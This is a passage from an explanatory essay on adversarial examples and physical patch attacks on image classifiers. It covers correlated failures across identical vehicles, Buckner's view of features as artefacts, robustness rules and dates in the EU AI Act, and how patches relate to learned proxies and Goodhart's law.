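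Many researchers who study distribution shift attribute both these errors and adversarial examples to networks learning superficial regularities that predict the labels in their training data. A change in the weather may disrupt some of these regularities by chance, while an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage.

Some of these regularities are invisible to people. Photographs with only the finest detail left look like plain grey rectangles, but a network trained and tested on them can still label half of ImageNet's test images correctly. Removing one weakness can make another worse. Adversarial training helps networks withstand changes in fine detail, but in one test it lowered accuracy in simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

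If patches and fog expose the same dependence on superficial cues, bad weather will cause errors even when nobody attacks the model. This is also a reason to spend less effort on patches alone. Gilmer and colleagues suggest training a model on several kinds of change, such as rotation or noise, and testing it on a kind left out of training. This tests whether the model can cope with something its designers did not anticipate.

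The common explanation fits some patches better than others. Some of Gu and colleagues' one-tile patches stopped working when shifted by a single pixel, and a weakness that precise may seldom matter in ordinary use.

### The same mistake in every copy

Suppose 1,000 drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of overlooking a particular sign. On average, one of them will miss it, and a different driver may miss the next sign. If 1,000 cars run the same model and a pattern on that sign reliably fools it, all of them will misread the sign. An average error rate measured on ordinary roads would not reveal this risk.

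Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their paper. He argued that the number of possible errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. A printable patch can meet all three conditions.

Someone still has to put the pattern in front of each camera. On the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the two patterns that worked fooled only one model. The danger is greatest where many identical systems process scenes that strangers can alter and no person checks the result. A software update might fix every unit at once, but manufacturers don't always provide one. Tesla, for example, decided not to fix the speed-sign error on its older hardware.

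### When is a strange label an error?

The discussion so far assumes that a feature people can't recognise is a fault. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) questioned that assumption. Researchers first blamed adversarial examples on networks that had fitted random noise in their training data. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues then showed that at least some perturbations contain useful information, so they could be treated as real properties of cats or birds. Buckner proposed a third possibility, that they are artefacts, which are produced partly by the method of observation but can still carry information. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps to show where the sun is, although there was no ring of light in the scene.

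Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum is

(4/π) [sin x + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …]

With one wave the highest point is 1.27, and with two it is 1.20. Adding more waves makes the peak narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but its height never falls below about 1.18. The peak reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about how high the signal goes, so whether it counts as an error depends on which of these someone wants to know.

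Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so the observations alone can't justify expecting green emeralds after that date. Similarly, when two features predict the labels of test photographs equally well, the photographs alone can't justify relying on one feature over the other for new images.

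People's preference for one feature over another doesn't show which is real. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see plumage contrasts that people can't. Buckner therefore suggests studying what produces each kind of feature, checking whether very different methods find it, and testing whether intervening on it changes anything else. A visual migraine that Buckner used to get from sunlight flickering through the trees on one cycling route illustrates the last test. Treating the migraine would not have changed the trees, even though it was a perfect sign of being in that forest.

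Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks that learned without labels. This makes the features look more like artefacts of one kind of training.

For a physical patch, however, the right answer is usually clear. Buckner points out that there is often no fact about what a computer-altered image "really" shows. But when the object is a banana on a table, "toaster" is the wrong label, whatever the status of the feature that produced it. A theory of artefacts would help engineers decide whether to remove that feature, since removing it might reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Such a theory matters more in fields like protein folding, where a network may use patterns that no scientist understands and nobody can check the answer by looking.

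### What the official texts require

The EU's AI Act treats adversarial examples as a risk that some companies must address. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, companies must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also covers accidental faults in the system's surroundings.

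The EU AI Act's provisions on robustness set no minimum level and don't mention patches. A company could argue, much as Gilmer and colleagues did, that a certain attack is too unlikely to justify a defence. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped their analysis would inform the technical standards.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates, partly because the standards were late:

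| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on sale before its compliance date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

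In the text of the Act published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, Article 15 does not apply directly to products under Section B of Annex I. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, into that section. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues don't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use, but they do recommend that researchers test each defence against strong attacks designed to defeat it. The EU article leaves such testing details to standards and benchmarks.

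### From patches to unintended proxies

Some people see adversarial examples as a small case of a wider problem, in which an AI system learns a proxy for what its designers wanted. Gilmer and colleagues use Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it, to make part of this connection.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's score for "toaster" is

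S = T + E

where T is how much the object really resembles a toaster and E is everything else that affects the score. In ordinary photographs T ranges from 0 to 10 and E from −1 to 1, so S is a good guide to T. Someone who searches for a high score may find a pattern with T = 0 and E = 30. The toaster sticker is a real case of this kind, because it raised the score more reliably than a photograph of a toaster did.

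Patches therefore support a limited version of the wider claim, that a learned measure can agree with the intended one on every ordinary test and still differ from it once inputs are optimised for a high score. This matters when engineers train one model to get high scores from another. The model in training then does what the attacker did, and may find inputs that score well for the wrong reasons even if nobody intended it to.

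Patch attacks are weaker evidence about what AI systems want or pursue. A person optimises the patch while the classifier stays fixed, and the classifier doesn't look for stickers or try to raise its score for the target class. A patch that makes a robot arm abandon its task shows that someone can disrupt the arm's behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether training gave the arm an unintended goal.

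A successful patch also does not prove that the network relies on a proxy in ordinary use. The traffic light pasted onto a bee, for example, did not prove that the network recognises real flies by coloured circles. Some attacks may exploit interference between stored features, and in those cases training may not have rewarded any proxy.

Being easy to fool also doesn't show that a concept is missing. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguises deceive people, and that classifiers written by hand can have the same weakness. A hunter who mistakes a decoy for a duck still knows what a duck is. To show that a system has learned the wrong goal, researchers would need to test it in situations where the intended goal and the suspected proxy call for different actions, and see which it follows.
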